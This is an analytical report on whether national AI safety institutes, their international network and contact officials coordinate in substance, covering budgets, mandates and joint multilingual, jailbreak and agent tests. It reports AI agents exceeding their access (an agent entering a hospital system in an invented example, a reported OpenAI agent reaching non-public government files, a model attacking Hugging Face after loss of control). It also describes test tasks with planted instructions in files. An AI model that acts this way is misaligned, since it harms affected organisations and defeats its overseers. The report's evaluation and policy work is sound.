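# Do national AI safety institutes and contact officials coordinate in substance or only in name?

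## What institutes, networks and contact officials are, and how to judge them

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded its institute in November 2023, the United States and Japan soon followed, and some of these bodies have since replaced "safety" in their names with "security" or "standards". In November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission formed an international network. More recently, governments have begun to arrange for offices that other states can contact when an AI system causes trouble across a border. A government can do all of this without changing how it behaves, and its founding documents are little help in judging whether it has changed, since they look much the same either way.

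### What each of them does

An institute's core work is evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Suppose the staff want to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into a company's computers. They first settle which decision the result should inform. Then they choose the tasks, such as attacking a copy of an office network with planted flaws. Next they try to get the model's best performance, which evaluators call capability elicitation, because a model given poor instructions or too little computing time can look harmless when it isn't. The staff also keep logs, check their own set-up for bugs and hold the settings steady so that they can compare scores from year to year.

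*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts cooperation among the core functions of the early institutes, which were meant to connect governments, companies, researchers and other institutes. Their ambitions varied widely. The British institute aimed to strengthen AI policy "globally", while the Japanese one described itself as a hub for information within Japan.

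A network of institutes is a standing arrangement through which institutes meet, agree on methods and sometimes test the same model together. The main one is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. At its launch in San Francisco, the Network issued a mission statement, not a treaty, in which the members described themselves as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

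A contact official is a person or office that a state has named to send and receive messages on AI safety with other states or an international body. Suppose a Canadian company finds that one of its AI agents, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, has left its test environment and logged in to the booking system of a hospital in Portugal. The company tells the Canadian contact official. She tells her counterpart in Lisbon which system the agent entered, when, from which internet addresses, and whether it is still active, and adds that nobody sent it there on purpose. The Portuguese official calls the national cyber security centre, whose staff block the addresses and ask for the logs. He then writes back to confirm that the intrusion has stopped.

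In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, named unauthorised access by an agent as a likely trigger for such a message. The assurance that the access was unintended may be the most valuable part of the message, because a rival government could otherwise take the intrusion for an attack.

One case shows what happens without a known address. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by e-mailing a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. Because the message came from a company, a contact official for other states would not have been the natural recipient. A better address would also have solved only part of the problem,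 because it would not have made OpenAI look for the breach sooner or report it sooner once it knew.

### No worldwide duty to name anyone

There appears to be no worldwide duty to name an AI safety contact official, and no worldwide register of such officials. The clearest sign is that leaders are still asking for the arrangements such a duty would rest on. In September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a statement endorsed by 22 political leaders. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website, calls for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" and asks UN members to explore a new international institution. It does not commit signatories to naming a contact. The statement is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted, and the United States,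 China, Britain and France did not sign it.

Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management within the next year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The General Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, and Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* described the division of responsibilities as unsettled. There are proposals for parts of such a framework. For example, an analysis from Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, proposes that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies draw up protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Because the office already exists, it could do this without waiting for a treaty.

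The clear exception is the EU, where Article 70 of the AI Act obliges each member state to designate a single point of contact. The European Commission publishes the list of all 27. *Single Point of Contact*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator that holds the role in Germany, describes a central address for the Commission's AI Office and other member states' authorities. The role exists so that states apply one law uniformly, which is a different job from warning another country out of hours about an AI agent that is out of control.

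### Why networks of officials might work

Diplomats negotiate slowly, on behalf of whole states. In *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (1974), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye objected to treating each state as a single unit. They drew attention to direct dealings between parts of different governments, conducted without control or close guidance from cabinets or chief executives. Such dealings are easier because officials know each other personally and departments within one government often disagree. For example, a tester in London may have more in common with a tester in Singapore than with the British trade ministry. International organisations can help like-minded officials form coalitions and define the problem.

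Anne-Marie Slaughter developed this into a general account of world politics in *A New World Order* (2004). She described networks of regulators, judges and legislators who work with their foreign counterparts. Some networks exchange information, while others help their members enforce the law or align their rules. This approach is attractive for AI because models change within months, a small number of specialists hold the relevant knowledge, and parliaments don't have to ratify test methods. A commentary from the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, makes a similar case, arguing that political agreement will be slow but that institutes can start now on common reporting standards and shared methods.

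These networks are quick because they are free from close political control, but that freedom is also their weak point. Officials can share only what their governments let them share, and a change of government can end the sharing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, makes the related point that sovereignty and unequal power limit what institutes can do together. A country with no large AI developer of its own has less to offer in exchange and little leverage if it gets nothing back.

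### Why they might be façades

The sceptics' theory comes from a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan on organisations such as schools. They argued that organisations adopt the formal structures that the society around them regards as modern and proper, because doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the structures help with the work. When the structure doesn't fit the daily work, the organisation keeps the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It also avoids close inspection, which would reveal the gap. Meyer and other colleagues later extended the idea to states, arguing that they copy ministries, constitutions and policies from a shared global model even though their needs are very different.

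For AI, this would mean that governments set up institutes because respected governments have them. The institutes would resemble one another on paper, but practice would not change. Such symbolic adoption need not be cynical, since officials may believe in the project but lack the staff or authority to carry it out.

Rapid spread does not settle which account is right, since useful inventions spread quickly too. Membership is also weak evidence of coordination. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, calls the Network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. Yet a page from the British institute, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), still listed the United States as a member in July 2026. Both statements could be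 true, because a state can remain a member without doing the work.

### When keeping a promise proves little

Even if every member does what it promised, an agreement may have changed little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point in 1996 in reply to scholars who had observed that states mostly comply with treaties and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. States may comply, they argued, because the treaties ask for little. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. If a government promises to publish an annual report that it already publishes, it will comply perfectly, but the agreement will have no depth.

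Suppose a state gains G(d) by breaking an agreement of depth d, and expects to lose L when the other parties retaliate. It complies as long as G(d) is no greater than L. In a shallow agreement G(d) is close to zero, so almost any L is enough and compliance is high without enforcement. As the agreement deepens, G(d) grows, and L must grow with it to keep the state complying. Good behaviour under shallow agreements is therefore very little evidence of how states would behave under deep ones.

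The inequality describes problems in which each side gains by cheating, but contact officials can help with problems in which both sides want the same outcome and lack only a way to reach it. Two governments that both want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack need a working telephone number more than they need penalties. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) similarly argues that transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially. In nuclear safety and disease control, states settled who tells whom before the emergency. Nuclear safety has a standard vocabulary for classifying accidents, and the international rules on disease outbreaks set deadlines for passing on a warning.

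The strength of this reply depends on how much the message would hurt its sender. A government loses little by warning about somebody else's model. But a warning that a leading company at home has lost control of its agents may embarrass the government, expose trade secrets and help a competitor, so the government is again tempted to stay silent. Mengesha recognises this problem too, and worries about "cheap talk", announcements that are easy to make and unlikely to be honoured. He proposes a registry in which governments and companies would file their planned responses to set scenarios in advance, with money at stake if they failed to act.

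### A yardstick with five grades

The scale below is this report's own. It is based on Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's idea that coordination counts when somebody acts differently because of it, and it adds the lower steps that usually have to come first.

| Grade | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A state has named an office | A law, decree or published address |
| 2 | The office answers | A reply to a real message or to a communication check (a test message), and the time it took |
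| 3 | The office exchanges information that is not public | Test results, incident details or model weaknesses that passed between states |
| 4 | The office produces joint work that members use at home | A national test, rule or guideline that takes up the shared method |
| 5 | A decision changes | A government or developer delays, alters or stops something that it would otherwise have done |

Non-public information has its own grade because sharing it is riskier than exchanging published papers. A leak of details on how to defeat a model's safeguards, for example, would help attackers. In a piece that AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would still withhold sensitive material on weapons and cyber attacks. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) tentatively proposes what the two best-known institutes should pass to the Network.

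In an invented example, ministers from twelve governments sign a statement on "deeper cooperation on AI safety", and each government names an office. Over two years, the officials meet nine times and publish a communiqué after every meeting. In the second year, one office learns from its own tests that a developer's unreleased model can find flaws in the control systems of waterworks, but it tells no one. A month later, the developer puts the model on sale in all twelve countries on the same day, with the safeguards it had already planned.

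This group gets grade 1 for its signatures and nine meetings. It would have reached grade 2 if an urgent message had received a reply, and grade 3 if the office had passed on the test result. Grade 4 would have required a common waterworks test that members ran in their own countries. The group would have reached grade 5 if its work had led to a delay or repair that the developer would not otherwise have made. Two other governments with no joint statement could reach grade 5 with one confidential e-mail if it led to such a delay or repair.

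An arrangement can skip a grade. Institutes can reach grade 4 without grade 3, for example, by writing useful joint guidance from public material alone. The Network's July 2026 guidance will count as grade 4 once members use it. Its completion is promising, but only as evidence that members can draft together. Not every arrangement needs to reach grade 5. An emergency line that is rarely needed but answered within minutes may be doing its whole job at grade 2.

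The yardstick will sometimes rate a working arrangement too low, because confidential exchanges leave few public traces. It can also rate an arrangement too high, because it is hard to tell what caused a decision to change. A developer that repairs a flaw after an institute reports it, for example, may have found the flaw already.

### Mandate, resources and formal powers

If some arrangements reach the upper grades and others don't, differences in mandate, resources and formal powers are the obvious suspects.

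A mandate is the law, decree or ministerial decision that gives a body its task. Officials without one may have no authority to send a foreign government anything sensitive, and a task that rests on a minister's decision can end when the minister leaves office. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that the British institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, away from AI safety in general and towards national security. After such a shift, partners abroad have to work out again what the institute may discuss with them. But a loose mandate is useful in a young field because it lets an institute take up a new risk without waiting for parliament.

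Resources mean money, skilled staff and computing power. An office with two generalists can forward a report of an incident but cannot judge whether the incident is serious. Triolo expected an American-Chinese incident channel to need its own technical staff, possibly inside the existing institutes. Funding does not always match the size of the task. The Slovenian newspaper Delo, in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers will tame artificial intelligence"), puts the main American testing body's annual budget at 15 million dollars and its British counterpart's at nearly 90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

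Formal powers allow a body to legally require information, access to a model or changes to a product. The argument for them is that a government cannot share information it never receives. According to Delo, no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. In China, many of the best technical experts work in institutes that cannot demand access to companies' most advanced models. The two governments could therefore have a working channel and still have no information to share through it.

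Britain's institute complicates the argument for formal powers. *Signals in the Noise* recounts how it won pre-release access, meaning permission to test models before the public can use them, by building trust with developers, without a law that compels them to grant it. Such access can be real but still depends on the companies' goodwill, so the case for formal powers rests mostly on what happens when companies stop cooperating. Researchers on national human rights institutions have had enough countries and years to test statistically which powers matter, whereas AI has only about ten institutes and three years of evidence. The effect of powers is also hard to isolate because a government that takes the risk seriously will tend to grant the money and the powers, and might have acted differently from its neighbours anyway.

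## How quickly states founded AI safety institutes, and with what money and powers

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Within a year, five more jurisdictions (Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the EU) had an institute or something close to one, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and planned to have it running by the end of April 2026.

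The total of seven institutes in a year depends on what counts as an institute, since the seven were not all new or of the same kind. The study of the first wave counted France's AI Evaluation Centre, but *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy website, listed France among the countries that had yet to announce a dedicated body. Singapore added the role to an existing research centre. The EU's AI Office tests models, but its main job is to regulate the AI market.

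### How long the institutes took to start work

Britain's institute could start at once because it already existed under another name. The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. Singapore also used an existing body. In May 2024 it designated its Digital Trust Centre, which had received its set-up money in 2022, as its institute. The American institute published its strategic vision in May 2024, six months after the institute was announced, and had around a dozen staff that year.

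A short delay therefore often means that a government had a team ready to rename. A renamed team can still become a capable institute. The British institute soon had dozens of researchers, some of them among the best in the field. But the date on which an institute first tests a model with its own staff and equipment would be a better measure of progress than its opening date, though it is harder to find.

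The table lists dates, money and powers. The entries for Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the EU come from 2024 and may be out of date. A dash means that evidence is missing, not that the answer is "none" or "no".

| Jurisdiction | Announced | Working | Legal basis | Money | Staff | Can it compel access to a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | At once, from a taskforce of April 2023 | Government decision | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year planned | Over 100 technical staff | No |
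| United States | November 2023 | Strategy published May 2024 | Executive decision; bill before Congress in July 2026 | $10m to $11m in fiscal 2026 | About a dozen in 2024 | No |
| Japan | — | February 2024 | Under the government's science council | — | — | No |
| EU | — | Early 2024 | AI Act | €46.5m to set up | — | Yes |
| Singapore | May 2024 | At once, from an existing centre | Designation of that centre | $37m to set up, in 2022 | — | — |
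| Canada | April 2024 (funding) | — | — | C$50m in total | — | — |
| France | By October 2024 | — | — | — | — | — |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | April 2026 (planned) | Branch of a government department | A$29.8m over four years | — | No |
| South Korea, India, Kenya | — | — | — | — | — | — |

South Korea's row is the most important gap, because the country's AI law may give its institute a statutory basis, though this still needs confirming. A statutory basis would make the institute less dependent on individual ministers, but the institute still could not demand a model from a company unless the law also gave it that power.

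The EU's AI Office is the only body in the table with a confirmed power of this kind, which it has because it is a regulator. The British, American and Australian institutes depend on agreements with companies. This may change in Britain, where the government was examining stronger legal protections against AI risks in October 2026, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

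### Australia joined the Network before it had an institute

Australia signed the Seoul Declaration, a summit statement on AI safety, in May 2024 and became a founding member of the Network that November. It announced its own institute a year later. It expected to be able to test advanced models in-house from 30 April 2026, 17 months after joining the Network.

*Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial papers that the government released under freedom of information law, shows that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources already had both staff working on international AI safety and parts of a system for monitoring risks and harms when it announced the institute. The department told its ministers that it would "continue" its work with the other members of the Network, which was due to meet in San Diego nine days after the announcement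 with the department attending.

Australia's AI Safety Institute lists several joint tests that the country contributed to with help from Australian researchers. They covered the testing of general-purpose models, the behaviour of AI in different languages, and risks from agents such as data leaks and fraud. Australia's membership therefore involved some practical work before the institute existed, but the country lacked a permanent team with its own budget and testing equipment.

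Australia's case shows that a state can hold a seat in the Network and help with joint work without having an institute. On the yardstick, Australia could even have been on its way to grade 4 without one, provided that its domestic agencies used the joint methods.

The institute adds A$29.8 million in spending over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. It is a branch of the department and has four teams. One tracks emerging risks, one tests models, one advises agencies and regulators, and one manages requests from across government and tracks whether regulators and agencies act on the risks the institute identifies. Tracking their response may be the institute's most important job, because many institutes can report worrying test results, but someone still has to check what was done about them.

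Australia's institute cannot force anyone to act. When the government announced it, Information Age reported that the institute would ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law. Three months later, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told the assistant minister that the institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had "no statutory powers". It has instead signed memorandums of understanding with leading AI companies. Another memorandum, with the British institute, covers joint research and staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

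The same papers show that the department told ministers the announcement would reaffirm commitments Australia had made at three international summits. It timed the news for the country's AI Week, to coincide with a business event at the National Press Club. The plan for establishing the institute was to be written in the week of the announcement. This looks a lot like symbolic adoption, but the papers also contain a recruitment plan, a purchasing process and a deadline for in-house testing, which a government interested only in publicity would hardly need. It is too early to tell whether the institute's findings change what regulators do.

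Countries that cannot afford an institute might pool their staff in a regional body. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has planned an AI safety network, although its legal status, budget and opening date are unconfirmed. Singapore, the only country in both groups, could connect it to the main Network. A shared team of ten specialists would probably serve a small country better than one overworked official in its own ministry. But the team would achieve little unless it had access to models and member countries acted on its findings.

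### What the budgets come to

The British institute has by far the largest confirmed budget of the national institutes. Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. The 2024 study of the first institutes had listed £100 million for the whole period until 2030. According to DSIT's latest annual report, the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models.

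In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). That equals two years of the planned budget, but the increase in annual spending depends on how many years the money has to cover.

Congress has been less generous. For fiscal 2026 it gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American centre, "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement. According to Federal Budget IQ, "up to" $10 million of this was for the centre, which tests the most advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, gave the same $10 million figure when it asked the House of Representatives to fund NIST's AI work in full.

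The centre had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) put the centre's current funding slightly higher, at $11.0 million, and requested $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. The same budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million, so the centre was clearly a priority.

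H.R. 9363, a bill to put the centre into law, would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because he could not yet say exactly what it would require. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that much of the difficulty is hiring, because the experts the centre needs can easily earn more at private companies.

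Delo gives $15 million for the United States and nearly $90 million for Britain. The British figure is right for 2025/26. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the £66 million for that year is about $89 million. The American figure is higher than any official figure for a year that Congress has already funded. The gap is therefore wider than the article suggests. Britain spent about eight times as much as the United States if American spending was $11 million, and nearly nine times as much if it was $10 million.

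Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which would fit the $15 million figure, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. If Congress grants CAISI the full $28 million, the funding ratio will fall to about three, not counting Britain's extra £120 million.

### How the names and tasks changed

The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute, after President Biden issued an executive directive on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". President Trump repealed Biden's order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. The institute stayed open, but in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still testing systems for safety and weaknesses, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands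 its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

Lutnick narrowed the centre's testing to "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) also quotes an instruction to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Partners abroad could still test models for dangerous abilities with the centre, but they could hardly expect its help in turning the results into common rules.

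On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Department of Commerce, and the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists demonstrable risks and defence against foreign regulation among the centre's tasks, as in 2025. Unlike the June 2025 renaming, which came with a change of job, this one seems mostly to have changed the vocabulary.

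Britain renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, the government gave the institute a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and promised to share the research with allies. The government also warned of risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so the shift towards national security did not formally end the older worry about losing control of AI.

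The 2024 study described the first three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical government bodies with a clear focus on safety and no regulatory powers. The British and American institutes still have no such powers, but two of the three have since dropped "safety" from their names. The study also suggested that a second wave of institutes might pay more attention to innovation, perhaps led by France. However, the United States, one of the founders, turned toward innovation, while Australia, a latecomer, built an institute close to the original model.

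Both governments are also moving their testers closer to the head of government. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that it would take over the British institute from DSIT, along with responsibility for AI strategy. In October the US administration was planning to have three senior officials from the centre work at the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason.

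Being close to the prime minister or president can help an institute's findings reach decision-makers, but it also makes it easier for politicians to control what the institute publishes. The American centre has already had this problem. Transformer reported that the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. The centre still had no permanent director in November, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

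More money alone would not fix this. The centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted the model in 2026, but the magazine Transformer found little sign that the test influenced the decision. Transformer rates the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington, but neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to them. No one has a legal duty to listen to the British institute either, yet it seems to have more influence, partly because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. That advantage may not survive a change of prime minister.

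### Why so many governments founded institutes

Governments may have founded AI safety institutes because of pressure from summits, imitation of other governments, real need, or industrial policy, meaning help for their own AI companies. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about when governments act and how they spend.

If summits were the main reason states founded these institutes, announcements should cluster around summits and funding should dwindle afterwards. The timing fits, as Britain launched its institute alongside the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and Singapore named its own in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The 2024 study describes both summits as key events for such announcements. The money fits less well, since American funding stayed level through a change of president and British funding has grown.

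Governments seem to have copied the idea of a safety institute more closely than its design. If they were imitating one another, as the sceptics' theory predicts, the institutes should look alike. The first three did, and the study traces all of them to the British preparations for Bletchley. But the later bodies include a regulator, a converted research centre and a French centre with a strong interest in innovation, and Australia added a team to follow up with its own regulators.

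The United States spends a fraction of what Britain does on its AI safety institute, even though need should be greatest where companies build the most capable models. This weakens the case that states founded institutes out of real need. China, the other leading AI power, has no specialised central body for AI safety, according to Delo. Its government has divided the work among several agencies that already had power over technology companies, so the lack of an institute there may not mean a lack of need.

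Need better explains the 2026 funding. Hürriyet Daily News linked the extra British funding to concern about security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. When Obernolte argued for a larger American budget, he also cited an incident in which OpenAI lost control of a model, which then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But NIST requested $28 million before OpenAI disclosed that incident, so the disclosure cannot explain all of the increase.

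NIST's stated reasons for the request point to industrial policy. Gates and Szakal listed faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance" first among their plans for the money, followed by testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. A centre that served mainly as industrial policy would publish the weaknesses of foreign models and withhold those of domestic ones. The latest news item on NIST's website, an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June 2026, hints at this. The administration reportedly stopped the centre's publications that same month. One item is weak evidence, but a longer run of such choices would be hard to explain by safety alone.

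The most likely explanation combines these causes. Summits and imitation explain why so many governments acted within a year and used the same name, while need explains more of the growth in 2026. The change in the American institute's task is hard to explain without industrial policy. More internal papers like Australia's would help to separate these causes, because they show what officials told ministers before the press release. Comparing the countries that signed the Bletchley declaration and founded an institute with those that signed but did not found one would also help. If the second group has done just as much testing through existing agencies, the institutes probably mattered less than their founders hoped.

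## The international network of institutes and its joint tests

Most of the institutes described so far belong to the Network, and its joint tests are the best public evidence of what they do together. The members ran three joint tests between late 2024 and mid-2025, mainly to improve methods of measurement rather than to judge particular models. That purpose limits how substantive the coordination in these tests could be.

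### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to work together on AI safety science. The UK government announced the same day that the signatories would launch an international network of publicly backed institutes like its own. The institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024.

The Network's membership differs slightly from the list of signatories to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Germany and Italy signed but have no seats of their own in the Network, although the EU has one. Kenya became a founding member without having signed, and it is still the only African member.

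The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work. Members plan to advance research on the risks and capabilities of AI, build common best practices for testing, find shared approaches to matters such as interpreting tests, and include countries at all levels of development. The statement qualifies all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and it lists joint tests and sharing the results of domestic tests only as things the work "may include". A member could therefore keep every promise in the statement without ever sharing a result, so the agreement has almost no depth in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense.

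The statement also creates no duty to warn other members about a dangerous model, sets no procedure for incidents and gives members no role in a developer's decision to release a model. Ten such different bodies probably would not have signed a statement with these commitments. The EU's AI Office is a regulator with legal powers over companies, while Australia did not have an institute yet, so some members could not have carried out a firm duty if they had accepted one.

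### Who coordinates the Network and who pays

The American institute was the Network's first chair. NIST's launch fact sheet, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, left governance details and meeting frequency for members to discuss in San Francisco. Neither the fact sheet nor the mission statement contains a voting rule.

The members seem to work by consensus. When they published their common positions on testing in February 2026, they listed unresolved matters separately, as open questions. Consensus makes membership comfortable, since no majority can overrule anyone, but it also lets a few reluctant members keep a subject off the agreed list.

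It is unclear whether the Network has its own budget or staff. At the launch, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes, but each funder kept control of its own money. For example, Australia's share went through its national science agency and South Korea's through its institute's programme. The total appears to count only one year of those two contributions, though South Korea planned to pay $7.2 million over four years.

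The joint tests relied on the members' own experts and software. A network like this is limited by what its most willing members will do, and in the tests those were mostly Singapore and Britain.

### The pilot test of Llama 3.1 405B

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They used three public benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with standard scoring. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU tests knowledge in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably already too easy to tell good models apart. The institutes used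 them anyway because they were more interested in comparing the testers than in testing the model.

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step before answering. The American institute measured an accuracy of 96.4%, the British institute 94.8% and the Singaporean institute 89.9%. The three then exchanged code and logs and reviewed the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. A right answer can be marked wrong if the program cuts the model off too early or reads the wrong number. After the institutes fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

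The original gap of 6.5 percentage points is large enough to matter. A law covering every model that scored above 92% would have applied to Llama in Washington and London but not in Singapore. The institutes found the error only because more than one of them had run the same test, which is a good reason to duplicate work even when the duplication looks wasteful.

On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately varied their instructions. The American team refined detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. The British and Singaporean teams gave only basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 and 77.5 respectively. The scores differed this time because each team had measured something slightly different, not because of a bug. The American score is closer to what the model can do with help from a skilled user, while the other two are closer to what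 a casual user would see. The institutes concluded that testers should report a range of scores across different instructions, which is sensible but less convenient for officials who want one number.

Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had given the model worked examples in English for every language, so the test design may have caused part of the gap. Members suggested that native speakers help design the next test.

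### Ten languages and two sets of hacking tasks

The members took up that suggestion in their next exercise, which they presented in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led a strand on languages, and Britain led one on cyber security.

For the language strand, the institutes took about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). They translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, although some languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different computing set-ups. A third model graded every answer, and people at the institutes who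 spoke the languages graded them again. The human grade counted where the two disagreed.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of answers from one of the two models tested were acceptable, compared with 73.7% from the other. It does not identify which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages. It trailed the best of them by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

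These results come from a single run in each language, often with few human graders, so small differences between languages mean little. The comparison between human and machine graders is more useful. They disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Usually the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help, and the machine grader had accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model replied that the hair needed its root and should be stored properly, and suggested that he might consult a lawyer. The machine grader accepted this answer, but the human grader did not.

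Canada's work on Cantonese showed that a shared test can give a wrong result in one country even when the translation is flawless. One prompt used T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* to test whether a model would help with copyright infringement. The Canadian graders pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request was legal there. Only someone who knows the local law is likely to notice such an error, so a network can catch problems that a single institute can't.

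In the cyber strand, Britain tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking exercises, and on a benchmark that France developed internally. It ran 800 attempts on Cybench and 130,000 on France's benchmark. Japan and South Korea supplied translations, and several members, including the United States, helped analyse the results. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members had learned from the pilot and agreed on instructions and software before they began, which saved time afterwards.

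The same document warns readers not to take the results as a sign that any model is unsafe or fit for release. The warning is reasonable given how rough the tests were, but it also means the members had ruled out in advance using them to decide whether to release a model, the use that would matter most to a developer.

### Testing AI agents

In July 2025, nine members ran a larger exercise on AI agents. The United States did not take part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led the one on cyber security.

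In Singapore's strand, each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as one for reading files. Some tasks were plainly harmful, like finding a fake passport, and a safe agent should refuse them. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, which the agent should ignore. In a third group, the agent could cause harm by accident. If asked to post a list of tweets, for example, it should notice that one of them contains a password. There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages. France contributed tasks from an existing benchmark, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on phishing and other fraud.

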